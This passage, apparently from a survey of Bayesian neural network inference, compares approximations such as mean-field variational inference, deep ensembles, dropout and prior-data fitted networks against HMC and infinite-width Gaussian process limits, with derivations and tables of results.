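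These scores measure predictive performance, as do those for the recent small-batch samplers of Sommer and colleagues and of Paulin and colleagues, so they don't justify changing the ranking by closeness to HMC. The 2024 version of Multi-IVON has been scored on closeness to HMC, and it did slightly better than the original on medical images and regression and slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

### Radio galaxies

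Mean-field inference looks much better in a study from astronomy. Mohan and Scaife trained networks to sort images of radio galaxies into two types, those brightest near the centre and those brightest at the edges. Labelled examples are scarce in this field, and the study had 584 images for training, 145 for validation and 104 for testing. The calibration error in the table compares the uncertainty of the predictions with how often they are wrong.

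| Method | Test error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, no augmentation | 6.2% | 12.7 |
| HMC, with augmentation | 4.2% | 14.8 |
| Variational inference, no augmentation | 3.8% | 12.3 |
| Variational inference, with augmentation | 3.9% | 12.8 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 networks | 7.7% | 24.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.9% | 25.8 |
| Laplace approximation, last layer only | 8.9% | 23.8 |

Mohan and Scaife name HMC without augmentation as the best calibrated method. Variational inference had a slightly lower average calibration error, but the error varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 6.

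Mohan and Scaife also tested whether the methods could recognise galaxies unlike those in the training data. They computed an energy score, $-\ln\sum_i e^{f_i}$, from each sampled network's raw class outputs $f_i$, and averaged it over the networks. A high score should indicate an unfamiliar image. HMC and variational inference separated the radio galaxies from photographs taken with optical telescopes, while the other methods' scores overlapped considerably. Only HMC also clearly separated them from radio galaxies of the same two types observed with a different telescope. Variational inference took 40 minutes on one graphics processor and HMC took 170 hours on two, so they recommend variational inference for future surveys.

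That is reasonable advice for the application, but it does not mean that variational inference was close to the posterior. Mohan and Scaife compared scores and did not measure agreement or total variation. Their variational method also had a different target, because its prior was ten times narrower than HMC's and it needed a cold posterior, which is one sharpened by raising it to a power greater than 1, in this case 100. HMC predicted well without sharpening. The HMC run is a weak reference in any case, because of the short trajectories discussed earlier. With 104 test images, the gap between variational inference and the deep ensemble is about four galaxies.

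### Which differences are larger than the reference's own error

If the three HMC chains have independent errors of equal size, the reference is an estimated 0.035 in total variation from the exact posterior on ordinary images and 0.063 on corrupted ones. We can be sure which of two methods is closer to the exact posterior only if their distances from the reference differ by more than twice these amounts.

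In the 2021 comparison, the single network is far enough behind the deep ensemble and all four samplers on ordinary images to meet this standard. On corrupted images, it is far enough behind only the three versions of stochastic-gradient HMC. No other difference in the 2021 table meets the standard. The deep ensemble, SGLD and stochastic-gradient HMC differ by 0.006 or less on ordinary images, so it is best to treat them as tied. The deep ensemble leads mean-field inference by 0.021. Seligmann and colleagues also found the deep ensemble ahead in 2023, but they used the same HMC samples, so their result is not an independent check for errors in those samples.

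The chains' disagreement also doesn't overturn the finding that every method using less compute than HMC approximates the posterior less well. The cyclical sampler is 0.099 from the reference, so it is at least 0.064 from the exact posterior. Under the same assumptions, a single HMC chain is about 0.060 away. For corrupted images, the cyclical sampler is at least 0.131 away and a single chain about 0.109.

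These conclusions change if the three chains missed the same region. Suppose that, for some image, the exact posterior gives one class a probability of 0.8, and the other 0.2 comes from a region that no chain visited. HMC would then give that class a probability of 1.0. An ensemble with the right number of members in the missing region would correctly give 0.8, but its total variation from HMC would be 0.2. An overconfident single network that gave 1.0 would get a perfect score. This error would make methods that cover several modes look worse than they are.

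Of the finer conclusions, the best supported is that ensembles match HMC more closely than single fits do. For every single-mode method that Seligmann and colleagues combined into ensembles, the ensemble had a lower total variation distance from HMC than a single fit, both on ordinary images and at each level of corruption they tested. The competition's winning entries support this too, and their scores came from other networks and datasets, with separate HMC runs.

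The ranking of the individual methods is less certain, but researchers could easily test it by scoring each method against each of the three published chains separately. If SWAG scored better than the deep ensemble against one chain and worse against another, their ranking would reflect differences between the chains more than differences between the methods.

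## What comparison with the Gaussian process limit found about cheaper methods

Researchers have also judged approximations against the Gaussian process limit, where they can prove that a method gets certain things wrong instead of only measuring its error on one network. They often also run HMC on a small finite network to check that the findings carry over.

### Uncertainty between two clusters of data

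Suppose a regression dataset has two clusters of inputs with a gap between them. We would expect uncertainty to be low at the clusters and higher in the gap. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved that two of the most common approximations can't always represent this in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

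With Monte Carlo dropout that never drops inputs, the output variance is provably a convex function of the input, so between two points it never exceeds the larger of the variances at those points. With a mean-field Gaussian, the variance cannot exceed the sum of the two, but this bound holds only on certain lines. On a line segment through the origin, for example, it applies to points closer to the origin than both ends. If the variance is 0.01 at each of two data clusters, it can be at most 0.01 between them with dropout, and at most 0.02 with a mean-field Gaussian where the bound applies. These bounds hold for any prior and training procedure.

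The proof starts by fixing the weights into the hidden units. The output is then $\sum_i w_i\,\psi(a_i(x))+b$, where $\psi$ is the ReLU function and each $a_i(x)$ is a straight-line function of the input. If the output weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$ are independent, the variance is

$$\sum_i \operatorname{Var}(w_i)\,\psi\big(a_i(x)\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}(b)$$

Each squared term is convex, so their sum is too. This completes the proof for dropout, where the inner weights are not random. In a mean-field fit the inner weights also vary, which adds a second term that may not be convex. Foong and colleagues bound this term instead, so the mean-field result is weaker.

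A small example shows why independence matters. Three hidden units, $\psi(x+1)$, $\psi(x)$ and $\psi(x-1)$, with output weights $c$, $-2c$ and $c$, combine to form a triangle that has height $c$ at $x=0$ and is zero at $x=-1$ and $x=1$. If $c$ is a standard Gaussian, the output's variance at $x=-1$, $0$ and $1$ is 0, 1 and 0. If the weights have the same variances (1, 4 and 1) but are independent, the output's variance at these inputs becomes 0, 1 and 8. To bring it back to 0 at $x=1$, the first two weights would need zero variance, which would also remove all the uncertainty at $x=0$.

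Convex variance in an approximation is not a fault if the exact posterior's variance is also convex, as it is in linear regression. Foong and colleagues tested this with two clusters of points in two dimensions and networks with 50 hidden units. HMC and the limiting Gaussian process gave almost indistinguishable answers, and both were much more uncertain in the gap between the clusters than at the data. The mean-field and dropout fits were as confident in the gap as at the data, so the missing uncertainty comes from the approximations and not from the model.

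Foong and colleagues proved that this restriction disappears with two hidden layers: both methods can come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function $h(x)$. For the mean-field case, their construction makes the first layers almost deterministic and gives the last hidden layer two units. One unit provides the mean, while the other outputs $\sqrt{h(x)}$ and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1, so it contributes a variance of $h(x)$.

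However, training did not find such solutions. Foong and colleagues measured overconfidence along the line joining the two clusters by dividing the limiting process's standard deviation by that of each fit. In the gap, the fits were often overconfident by a factor of about ten, and adding layers did not help. When training started from a mean-field fit that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, the fit lost that uncertainty. This suggests that the objective is at least partly responsible, and it weakens the argument that independent weights are adequate in deep networks. HMC supported the reference only for one and two hidden layers, because Foong and colleagues could not ensure that it converged in deeper networks.

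The missing uncertainty can harm active learning, where a model chooses which data to label next. Foong and colleagues tested this on a ship-engine dataset with 14 inputs. They started with five labelled points and added one point at a time, 50 times, always choosing the one with the highest predicted variance. The table gives the final test error, on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1.

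| Method | One hidden layer, chosen points | One hidden layer, random points | Four hidden layers, chosen points | Four hidden layers, random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field fit | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by mean-field uncertainty did far worse than choosing them at random. The method kept selecting points on the outside of the dataset and ignored whole clusters near the middle. Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they had seen active learning fail on it, so the table shows how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

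### Mean-field fits in very wide networks

Making the network wider can make a mean-field fit worse. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that as the width grows, the predictions of the best mean-field fit return to those of the prior, as if there had been no data. The dataset stays fixed, and the result requires:

- a fully connected network, of any depth, with the usual scaling that leads to the Gaussian process limit
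- an activation function that is odd, meaning $\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$, and has a bounded slope, such as tanh
- Gaussian noise with a fixed variance

A bias on the output can still shift all predictions by a constant. Under the same conditions, the exact posterior approaches the NNGP posterior, which does reflect the data.

The simplest case is a linear network with $M$ hidden units, whose output at the input 1 is $f=\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_j a_jb_j$. All weights have standard Gaussian priors. Suppose we observe an output of 1 with noise variance 0.1. As $M$ grows, the exact posterior mean of $f$ approaches 0.909.

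A mean-field fit maximises the expected log likelihood minus the KL divergence from the fit to the prior. Under the prior, the expected squared error is $1+1=2$, so the expected log likelihood is $2/(2\times0.1)=10$ below its maximum. The best fit therefore can't have a KL divergence above 10, or the prior itself would score better. Because the weights are independent, the mean output is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_j\mathbb{E}[a_j]\,\mathbb{E}[b_j]\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\cdot\frac12\sum_j\big(\mathbb{E}[a_j]^2+\mathbb{E}[b_j]^2\big)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\sqrt M}\;\le\;\frac{10}{\sqrt M}$$

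This is at most 0.1 with 10,000 hidden units and 0.01 with a million. The exact posterior reaches 0.909 by making $a_j$ and $b_j$ slightly correlated in every unit, which a mean-field fit can't do. With 10,000 units, a covariance of about 0.009 in each is enough.

The general proof is similar. Coker and colleagues bound the KL divergence by a constant independent of the width $M$, then show that a fit with bounded divergence can shift the mean and variance of the predictions by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt M$. As the width grows, this shift goes to zero, and so does the improvement in fit that would justify any divergence from the prior. For some other likelihoods, including the logistic likelihood for classification, they prove only that the mean and variance of the network's output converge to their prior values.

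The activation has to be odd because otherwise the average output of a hidden unit is not zero, and small shifts in the output weights can add up. In the earlier example where all hidden units output 1, the mean-field fit has the correct mean of 0.909, but with 10,000 units its variance is 0.999 instead of the exact 0.091, so the data barely affect its uncertainty. For ReLU networks, Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which the fit's mean does not return to the prior's. On other datasets it was unclear whether the mean would return, but the fit to the data got worse with width on all of them.

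The theorem gives no guarantee at ordinary network and dataset sizes. With $N$ observations, $L$ hidden layers and width $M$, the bounds guarantee that the fit is close to the prior only if $N^{L+1}/M$ is small, which for 1,000 observations and one hidden layer requires far more than a million units. In practice the effect appeared at much smaller widths. With two observations, at −1 and +1, the predicted mean was within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the width passed 1,000. The theorem does not apply to the mean-field fits that Izmailov and colleagues compared with HMC, because the Swish activation is not an odd function and their prior variance did not shrink with width.

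People often weaken the pull towards the prior when they train mean-field networks. Seligmann and colleagues, for example, cut it to a fifth. Coker and colleagues suggest that weakening it may work by undoing an excessive penalty.

### Whether exact inference flags unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often test approximations on out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. This is a fair test of how well an approximation matches the exact posterior only if the exact posterior itself gives uncertain predictions for such inputs. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) used the infinite-width limit to examine whether it does.

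They begin with a thought experiment in which only two functions are possible, and the two differ at every input. Once the data rule out one function, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even for inputs unlike the data. High uncertainty far from the data therefore requires a prior that allows many functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere.

A common choice of kernel for Gaussian processes, the squared exponential, gives such a prior:

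$$K(x,x')=\exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\Big)$$

The length $l$ sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. The prior variance is the same everywhere, and an observation reduces the variance only nearby. D'Angelo and Henning found that, with points drawn from two Gaussian clusters, the posterior standard deviation was low around the data and high elsewhere.

With a ReLU network's kernel, the prior variance depends on the input, and the covariance does not simply fall with distance. Without biases, multiplying an input by ten multiplies every function's output by ten. If we observe an output of 1 at some input $x$ without noise, the exact posterior therefore assigns probability 1 to an output of 10 at $10x$, even if $10x$ is far from all the training data. Biases weaken this effect, but D'Angelo and Henning saw no theoretical justification for using a ReLU network's uncertainty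 to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

Networks with cosine activations, or with units that respond only near a centre point, do better. Their limiting kernels are close to the squared exponential, and their uncertainty behaved similarly in the two-cluster problem. HMC on finite networks of moderate width gave the same patterns as the corresponding limits, so the differences between architectures do not come from the infinite width.

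D'Angelo and Henning also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on 1,000 images of two handwritten digits, treating the task as regression. Its highest uncertainty on a test digit was much greater than its lowest uncertainty on a picture of clothing. This comparison of extremes shows that the ranges overlap, but not how well the model separates digits from clothing on average. In experiments by Adlam and colleagues, the NNGP was less confident than trained networks about photographs of unfamiliar objects, so its uncertainty can still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

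There may also be a conflict between detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting well. On data from a periodic function, a periodic kernel had a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the squared exponential kernel. But its uncertainty was also low far outside the range of the data, because the kernel assumes that the pattern continues. That low uncertainty is correct if the pattern does continue, but it makes the model useless for detecting new inputs. How well a method detects unfamiliar inputs is therefore not a reliable measure of how closely it matches the exact posterior.

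### What a very wide deep ensemble computes

Deep ensembles also have an exact description at infinite width. It uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another:

$$\Theta(x,x')=\sum_i\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_i}$$

The sum is over all the weights, each written as a standard Gaussian times a fixed scale factor. If the output at $x'$ is too low by $e$, a gradient step on the squared error with a small learning rate $\eta$ raises the output at $x$ by about $\eta\,\Theta(x,x')\,e$. In the infinite-width limit, the output weights contribute exactly the NNGP kernel $K$ to the sum, and the weights in earlier layers contribute the rest.

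Unlike a finite network's NTK, an infinitely wide network's NTK does not depend on the random starting weights or change during training, so training has an exact solution. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) uses this to derive the distribution of fully trained networks that results from random starting weights. The derivation assumes a squared-error loss, a sufficiently small learning rate and no penalty on the weights.

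Let $f_0$ be the function before training, and let $X$ and $y$ be the training inputs and outputs. The trained function is

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+\mathbf a^\top\big(y-f_0(X)\big),\qquad \mathbf a^\top=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$$

The starting function $f_0$ is a draw from the Gaussian process with kernel $K$, so an infinitely large ensemble has mean and variance

$$\mu(x)=\mathbf a^\top y,\qquad v(x)=K(x,x)-2\,\mathbf a^\top\mathbf k+\mathbf a^\top\mathbf K\,\mathbf a$$

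where $\mathbf K$ and $\mathbf k$ contain the same kernel values as in the formula for the NNGP posterior.

Consider again the ReLU network with one hidden layer and a single noise-free observation of 1 at an input 60 degrees away. The NNGP kernel is 1 between an input and itself and 0.609 between the two inputs. The inner weights add 1 and 0.333, so the NTK is 2 and 0.942. Whenever training raises the output at the observed input by 1, it raises the output at the other input by $0.942/2=0.471$. The ensemble's mean there is therefore 0.471, and its variance is

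$$1-2\times0.471\times0.609+0.471^2\approx0.648$$

The exact posterior has a mean of 0.609 and a variance of 0.629. Its variance is close to the ensemble's, but the ensemble has learned noticeably less about the function's value. Replacing 0.471 with 0.609, which minimizes the variance, gives the exact posterior. The same holds for any number of noise-free observations, so in this limit a deep ensemble is always at least as uncertain as the exact posterior.

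The ensemble's answer also fails the martingale test. Before training, the function's value at the new input has variance 1. If the output at the other input is drawn from the untrained networks' predictions, the ensemble's mean has variance $0.471^2\approx0.222$. Adding the remaining variance of 0.648 gives 0.870, but the sum should be 1. The exact posterior gives $0.371+0.629=1$. Lee, Xiao and colleagues conclude that gradient descent doesn't in general sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model. They note an exception for networks with identity activations and no biases, because $\Theta$ is then a multiple of $K$.

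On image classification, Izmailov and colleagues found the opposite error, with deep ensembles more confident than HMC. The theory covers noise-free regression, so this result does not contradict it, but the result does mean that the mismatch between the two kernels can't explain the overconfidence. The theory also assumes an infinitely large ensemble. With five members, the random error in an estimated variance is typically about 70% of the variance itself, far larger than the difference between 0.648 and 0.629.

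### Changing the ensemble so that it samples a posterior

The ensemble doesn't sample from a posterior because its initial functions have kernel $K$, while training changes them according to a different kernel, $\Theta$. One remedy is to train only the output weights, which makes $\Theta$ equal to $K$. Each trained network is then an exact sample from the NNGP posterior in the infinite-width limit, but the hidden layers keep their random initial weights.

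He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, train all the layers and change the starting functions instead. They add a fixed random function with kernel $\Theta-K$ to each network. To build it, they draw a second set of weights $w^*$, set its output weights to zero, and compute

$$\delta(x)=\nabla_w f(x,w_0)\cdot w^*$$

where $w_0$ are the network's own starting weights. Training never changes $\delta$. For noisy data, they also add random noise to each member's training outputs and penalise movement away from the starting weights. In the infinite-width limit, each trained network plus its $\delta$ is an exact sample from the posterior of a Gaussian process whose prior kernel is $\Theta$.

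This is a real posterior, but for a different prior. The table continues the example with one noise-free observation, using inputs at three angles from it.

| Angle | Mean, exact NNGP | Mean, both ensembles | Variance, exact NNGP | Variance, standard ensemble | Variance, modified ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.881 | 0.801 | 0.224 | 0.230 | 0.716 |
| 60° | 0.609 | 0.471 | 0.629 | 0.648 | 1.556 |
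| 90° | 0.318 | 0.159 | 0.899 | 0.924 | 1.949 |

Much of the increase comes from the modified ensemble's prior variance, which is 2 instead of 1. The observation also removes a smaller share of that variance, 22% at 60 degrees compared with 37% for the NNGP. Making the ensemble Bayesian therefore moves it further from the original network's exact NNGP posterior. At 60 degrees, the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ to that posterior is 0.47 for the modified ensemble and 0.14 for the standard one.

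The extra caution sometimes helped when the test data differed from the training data. He and colleagues trained networks on 700,000 flights from early 2008 to predict delays. Their ensembles did slightly worse than standard ones on the flights that came next, but better on flights from much later in the year. On handwritten digits, their error was about 0.2 percentage points higher than that of standard ensembles. But when the test also included images of letters, with every prediction on a letter counted as wrong, their error on predictions made with at least 60% confidence was more than 15% lower. The two kinds of ensemble showed no clear difference when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on both CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The size of the gain depends on a scale setting that trades performance on familiar data against caution on unfamiliar data.

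### Networks trained to output posterior predictions

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) approximates the posterior differently. It is a network, usually a transformer, that takes a whole training set and a new input and outputs the posterior predictive distribution directly. Its developers train it once, on a very large number of artificial datasets drawn from a prior. TabPFN is the best-known example. In *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted*, Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) argue that PFNs will come to dominate Bayesian prediction.

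For each artificial dataset, training minimises the negative log probability that the network $q$ gives to a held-out output. Averaged over the prior, this loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(y\mid x,D)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\big]+\text{constant}$$

A perfectly trained PFN would therefore output the exact posterior predictive distribution $p$. The constant is usually unknown, so we can't tell from the loss alone how far a real PFN's output is from $p$. But if the prior is a Gaussian process, we can compute $p$ exactly. In the 60-degree example, a PFN trained on functions from the one-layer ReLU prior should give a mean of 0.609 and a variance of 0.629.

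A PFN's output format limits how closely it can match a Gaussian. *Decoupled-Value Attention for Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) explains that these networks usually divide the output range into bins and predict a probability for each. If the bins are 0.1 wide and the density is flat within each bin, the predicted standard deviation can't fall below about 0.03, so the network overstates the uncertainty wherever the data determine the function more precisely than that.

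*SelectPFN* (Luo, 2026) used a Gaussian process to test a PFN that also estimates which input variables matter. With few enough variables, one can compute the exact Gaussian process posterior for every possible subset and add up the probabilities. With more training and a larger model, the error in the PFN's probabilities that a variable matters fell from 0.047 to 0.028, and its excess log loss over the exact posterior fell from 0.036 to 0.016. The remaining gap is small, and these results suggest that more training would narrow it further. However, the test problem was simple enough to solve exactly, while the network is intended for problems with hundreds of variables.

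Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, found the existing evidence limited. Earlier tests used few input variables and small datasets, and in one comparison the MCMC reference predicted worse than the prior-data fitted network (PFN) being evaluated. They trained a large PFN on classification problems whose labels came from random networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. The posterior under that prior has no exact formula, so they ran 24 MCMC chains on each problem as the reference. The reference predicted slightly better than the PFN, as a good reference should.

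The gap was largest for dataset sizes that were rare in training. This is expected because the loss weights each kind of dataset by its prior probability. If one dataset in 1,000 is unusual, a KL divergence of 1 on all such datasets adds only 0.001 to the average. A PFN can therefore have a near-optimal average loss and still be far from the posterior on a user's dataset.

No reference posterior exists for the elaborate priors behind the leading PFNs, so Hülskamp and colleagues trained several PFNs independently and compared them. For example, if the exact probability of a class is 0.7 and two networks give 0.6 and 0.8, their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong, and averaging them removes the error. If both give 0.8, only a reference could reveal the error. Averaging independently trained networks consistently improved predictions on real tables, so comparing networks can detect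 at least some of their error.

Simple problems with known answers can expose failures that don't show up in the average loss. Müller and colleagues trained the original PFN architecture to predict coin flips after seeing only heads. If all probabilities of heads are equally likely beforehand, the exact probability that the next flip is heads is 2/3 after one head and 101/102 after a hundred. The network could not learn these predictions because its architecture can't count identical examples. The second version of TabPFN adds random noise features to the data to make identical examples distinguishable.

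## Where the infinite-width limit departs from finite networks

The Gaussian process formulas are exact only at infinite width. Real networks have from a few dozen to a few thousand units per layer, and their posteriors can differ a lot from the Gaussian process posterior even when the priors are nearly the same. The size of the difference depends on the width relative to the depth and to the number of training examples.

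### Random networks of finite width

Take the ReLU network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and no biases. For fixed inner weights, its output at a given input is Gaussian with variance $\hat K$, so its fourth moment is $3\hat K^2$. Averaging over the inner weights gives the output's excess kurtosis:

$$\frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[\hat K^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\hat K]^2}-3=\frac{3\operatorname{Var}(\hat K)}{\mathbb{E}[\hat K]^2}$$

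If a unit's input $g$ is a standard Gaussian, $\phi(g)^2$ has mean $1/2$ and mean square $3/2$, so its variance is $3/2-1/4=5/4$, or five times its squared mean. Averaging over $m$ independent units divides this ratio by $m$, which gives the excess kurtosis of $15/m$ mentioned earlier, or 0.3 for 50 units and 0.015 for 1,000. A Gaussian output lies more than three standard deviations from zero 0.27% of the time, compared with about 0.45% for the network with 50 units and 0.28% for the one with 1,000.

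The departure grows with depth. With $\sigma_w^2=2$, each hidden layer multiplies the output's variance by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/m$, so a network with $L$ hidden layers has an excess kurtosis of $3\big[(1+5/m)^L-1\big]$, which is close to $15L/m$ when $L/m$ is small.

| Units per layer | 1 hidden layer | 5 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 1.83 | 4.78 |
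| 200 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, found the same pattern in linear networks, where the variance of the random kernel is proportional to depth divided by width. Samples of 10,000 random networks confirmed this. The kernel varies less in a locally connected network than in a convolutional one. A convolutional network reuses the same weights at each position in an image, while a locally connected network uses separate weights at each position and so averages over more independent weights.

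### A kernel that the data cannot change

A finite network can also adapt to its data because its kernel is random. Each setting of the inner weights gives its own kernel and Gaussian process prediction. The posterior averages these predictions, giving more weight to kernels under which the observed outputs are likely. Pleiss and Cunningham (2021), in *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, write the posterior mean as a mixture of this kind and show that it collapses to a single kernel as the width grows. The observed outputs then no longer affect which kernel is used.

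In the standard infinite-width limit, the architecture and prior variances determine the last layer's kernel, so training data can't change it. Aitchison argues that this removes a central advantage of deep networks. For example, people often train a network on a large set of photographs and reuse its hidden layers for a task with few labelled examples. In the limit, training on the photographs first can't help.

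Aitchison trained a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared its kernel, before and after training, with that of the corresponding infinite network. The two kernels were highly correlated at every layer before training, but afterwards the correlation was only about 0.5 at the first layer and fell almost to zero at the last. The trained network's kernel had moved towards the kernel of the labels, which is high for two images of the same class and low otherwise.

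This network came from ordinary training, so the experiment does not measure how far the exact posterior would have moved. Aitchison's analysis of deep linear networks suggests that a trained network and the exact posterior can differ. Training with weight decay is a search for the peak of the posterior, where the hidden layers move towards the labels at any width. In samples from the whole posterior, they do so when the width is comparable to the number of outputs, but stay close to the prior when the width is much larger. A wide trained network may therefore learn features that the exact posterior of the same network would not.

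### When width and data grow together

The standard limit holds the dataset fixed while the width goes to infinity. In practice, the number of training examples $n$ is often at least as large as the width $m$, and then the data can change the kernel even in a very wide network.

The simplest case is a linear network with one hidden layer that fits its data without noise. For its predictions, the main effect of the data is to multiply the limiting kernel $\mathbf K$ by a common factor $q$. When $n$ and $m$ are both large, the posterior concentrates on the value of $q$ that minimises

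$$m\,(q-\ln q)+n\Big(\ln q+\frac rq\Big),\qquad r=\frac1n\,y^\top\mathbf K^{-1}y$$

The term multiplied by $m$ comes from the prior and is smallest at $q=1$, while the term multiplied by $n$ comes from the data and is smallest at $q=r$. Here $r$ measures the size of the observed outputs relative to their expected size under the limiting prior, and it averages 1 for data drawn from that prior. If $m$ goes to infinity while $n$ stays fixed, the prior term dominates and $q$ approaches 1. If both grow at the same rate, $q$ approaches a value between 1 and $r$.

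Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved this joint limit for any number of hidden layers $L$. With weights scaled so that the prior variance stays constant from layer to layer, the factor $u$ for each layer satisfies

$$1-u=\frac nm\Big(1-\frac{r}{u^{L}}\Big)$$

The posterior mean is the same as in the Gaussian process limit, but the posterior variance is $u^L$ times as large. For one hidden layer, the equation gives these factors:

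| Training examples per hidden unit ($n/m$) | Variance factor if $r=0.25$ | Variance factor if $r=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 3.26 |

In a finite network, surprisingly large outputs raise the variance everywhere and surprisingly small ones lower it. This does not happen in the infinite-width limit. The mean is the same in both cases, so comparing point predictions would not reveal the difference.

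More layers bring the variance factor closer to $r$. For example, a network with five hidden layers of 1,000 linear units, trained on 1,000 examples with $r=4$, has $u^6=4$. Its variance is therefore $4^{5/6}\approx3.17$ times the limit's, although its prior has an excess kurtosis of only 0.03. The limit's posterior can thus be inaccurate even when the prior is nearly Gaussian at any single input.

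*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) gives exact formulas for these noise-free posteriors at any finite width, depth and dataset size, as long as there are no more examples than input dimensions. For layers of equal width, the paper defines the effective depth of the prior as $L/m$ and that of the posterior as $Ln/m$, which are 0.005 and 5 in the example. When depth and dataset size are both large but much smaller than the width, the network's size affects the posterior only through $Ln/m$. As $Ln/m$ grows, the posterior approaches the one obtained by choosing the prior variance that makes the data most probable, which gives a variance factor of $r$ in the formula above. A deep enough linear network therefore adjusts its scale to the data without the prior having to be tuned.

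The infinite-width limit also departs from finite networks when the prior variances are badly scaled. If each hidden layer multiplies the prior variance by 1.5, ten layers multiply it by about 58 in the Gaussian process limit, and the variance grows without bound as more layers are added. But Li and Sompolinsky show that with at least one training example for every three hidden units, the posterior variance of a network with the same prior scaling approaches a finite value as depth increases.

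They also identify a sharp change when the number of examples $n$ exceeds the number of hidden units $m$. Below that point, the output weights alone can fit the training data exactly, whatever the inner weights are. Above it, the output weights generally can't fit arbitrary outputs on their own, so the inner weights have to adapt.

### Checks against sampled posteriors

For nonlinear networks, Li and Sompolinsky proposed replacing the linear kernel in their equations with the ReLU kernel. They had no derivation for this step, but in simulations it worked well for networks of modest depth that were not too narrow.

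*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Baglioni, Keup and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to other activation functions, noisy data and convolutional layers. Its main approximation treats the kernel of a nonlinear network as if it fluctuated like that of a linear one. For ReLU networks with a single output, this gives the same equations Li and Sompolinsky had guessed. A fully connected network then behaves like a Gaussian process whose kernel is the NNGP kernel multiplied by one number that depends on the data. With noisy data, this number also affects the posterior mean, because it changes the balance between signal and noise.

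They tested the theory against posterior samples from finite networks with 200 units per layer, trained on handwritten digits. They drew the samples with a Langevin sampler and the no-U-turn version of HMC, varying the depth and the number of training examples. The theory accounted for 99.3% of the variation in training error and 99.9% of the variation in test error. These errors combine the squared error of the mean prediction with the posterior variance, so this comparison tests the variance only indirectly and as an average over test images.

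The agreement was worse when the network was deep and the dataset large. With more than five hidden layers, Baglioni and colleagues also found metastability, meaning that a sampler can stay in one region for a long time before moving to another, so the sampled posteriors are also less reliable at those depths. In a separate test on random networks, large changes in the kernel's scale were more common in ReLU networks with three or five layers than the theory predicts, so such networks may adapt somewhat more easily.

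A single factor also can't express everything a network might learn, because it changes how much the function varies overall but not which pairs of images the network treats as similar. For convolutional networks, however, the theory allows the data to change how strongly different pairs of image regions contribute to the kernel.

### Trained networks and their infinite-width kernels

The largest direct comparison between finite networks and their infinite-width limits tests prediction, using ordinary training instead of posterior sampling. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz et al., 2020) compared finite networks with the corresponding infinite-width kernels on CIFAR-10. It used three ReLU architectures: a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 units, and two convolutional networks, each with eight layers of 512 channels. One of the convolutional networks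 pools its final features by averaging them over all positions in the image. Both the networks and the kernels treated classification as regression.

The basic networks were trained with a small learning rate and no weight decay, as the theory of wide networks assumes. The tuned networks in the table could use a large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping. The figures are test accuracies for networks with each weight parameterized as a standard Gaussian times a fixed scale, as in the infinite-width theory.

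| Architecture | Basic network | Ensemble of 64 basic networks | Tuned network | NNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46% | 58% | 55% | 59% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 61% | 71% | 77% | 67% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 81% | 85% | 82% | 78% |

For fully connected networks, the kernel beat even the tuned network, and only the ensemble came close. Lee and colleagues conclude that these networks do worse than the kernel mainly because their predictions vary with the random starting weights, a variation that averaging removes. For convolutional networks, the basic network beat the kernel when it had pooling, but without pooling a single network beat it only after tuning.

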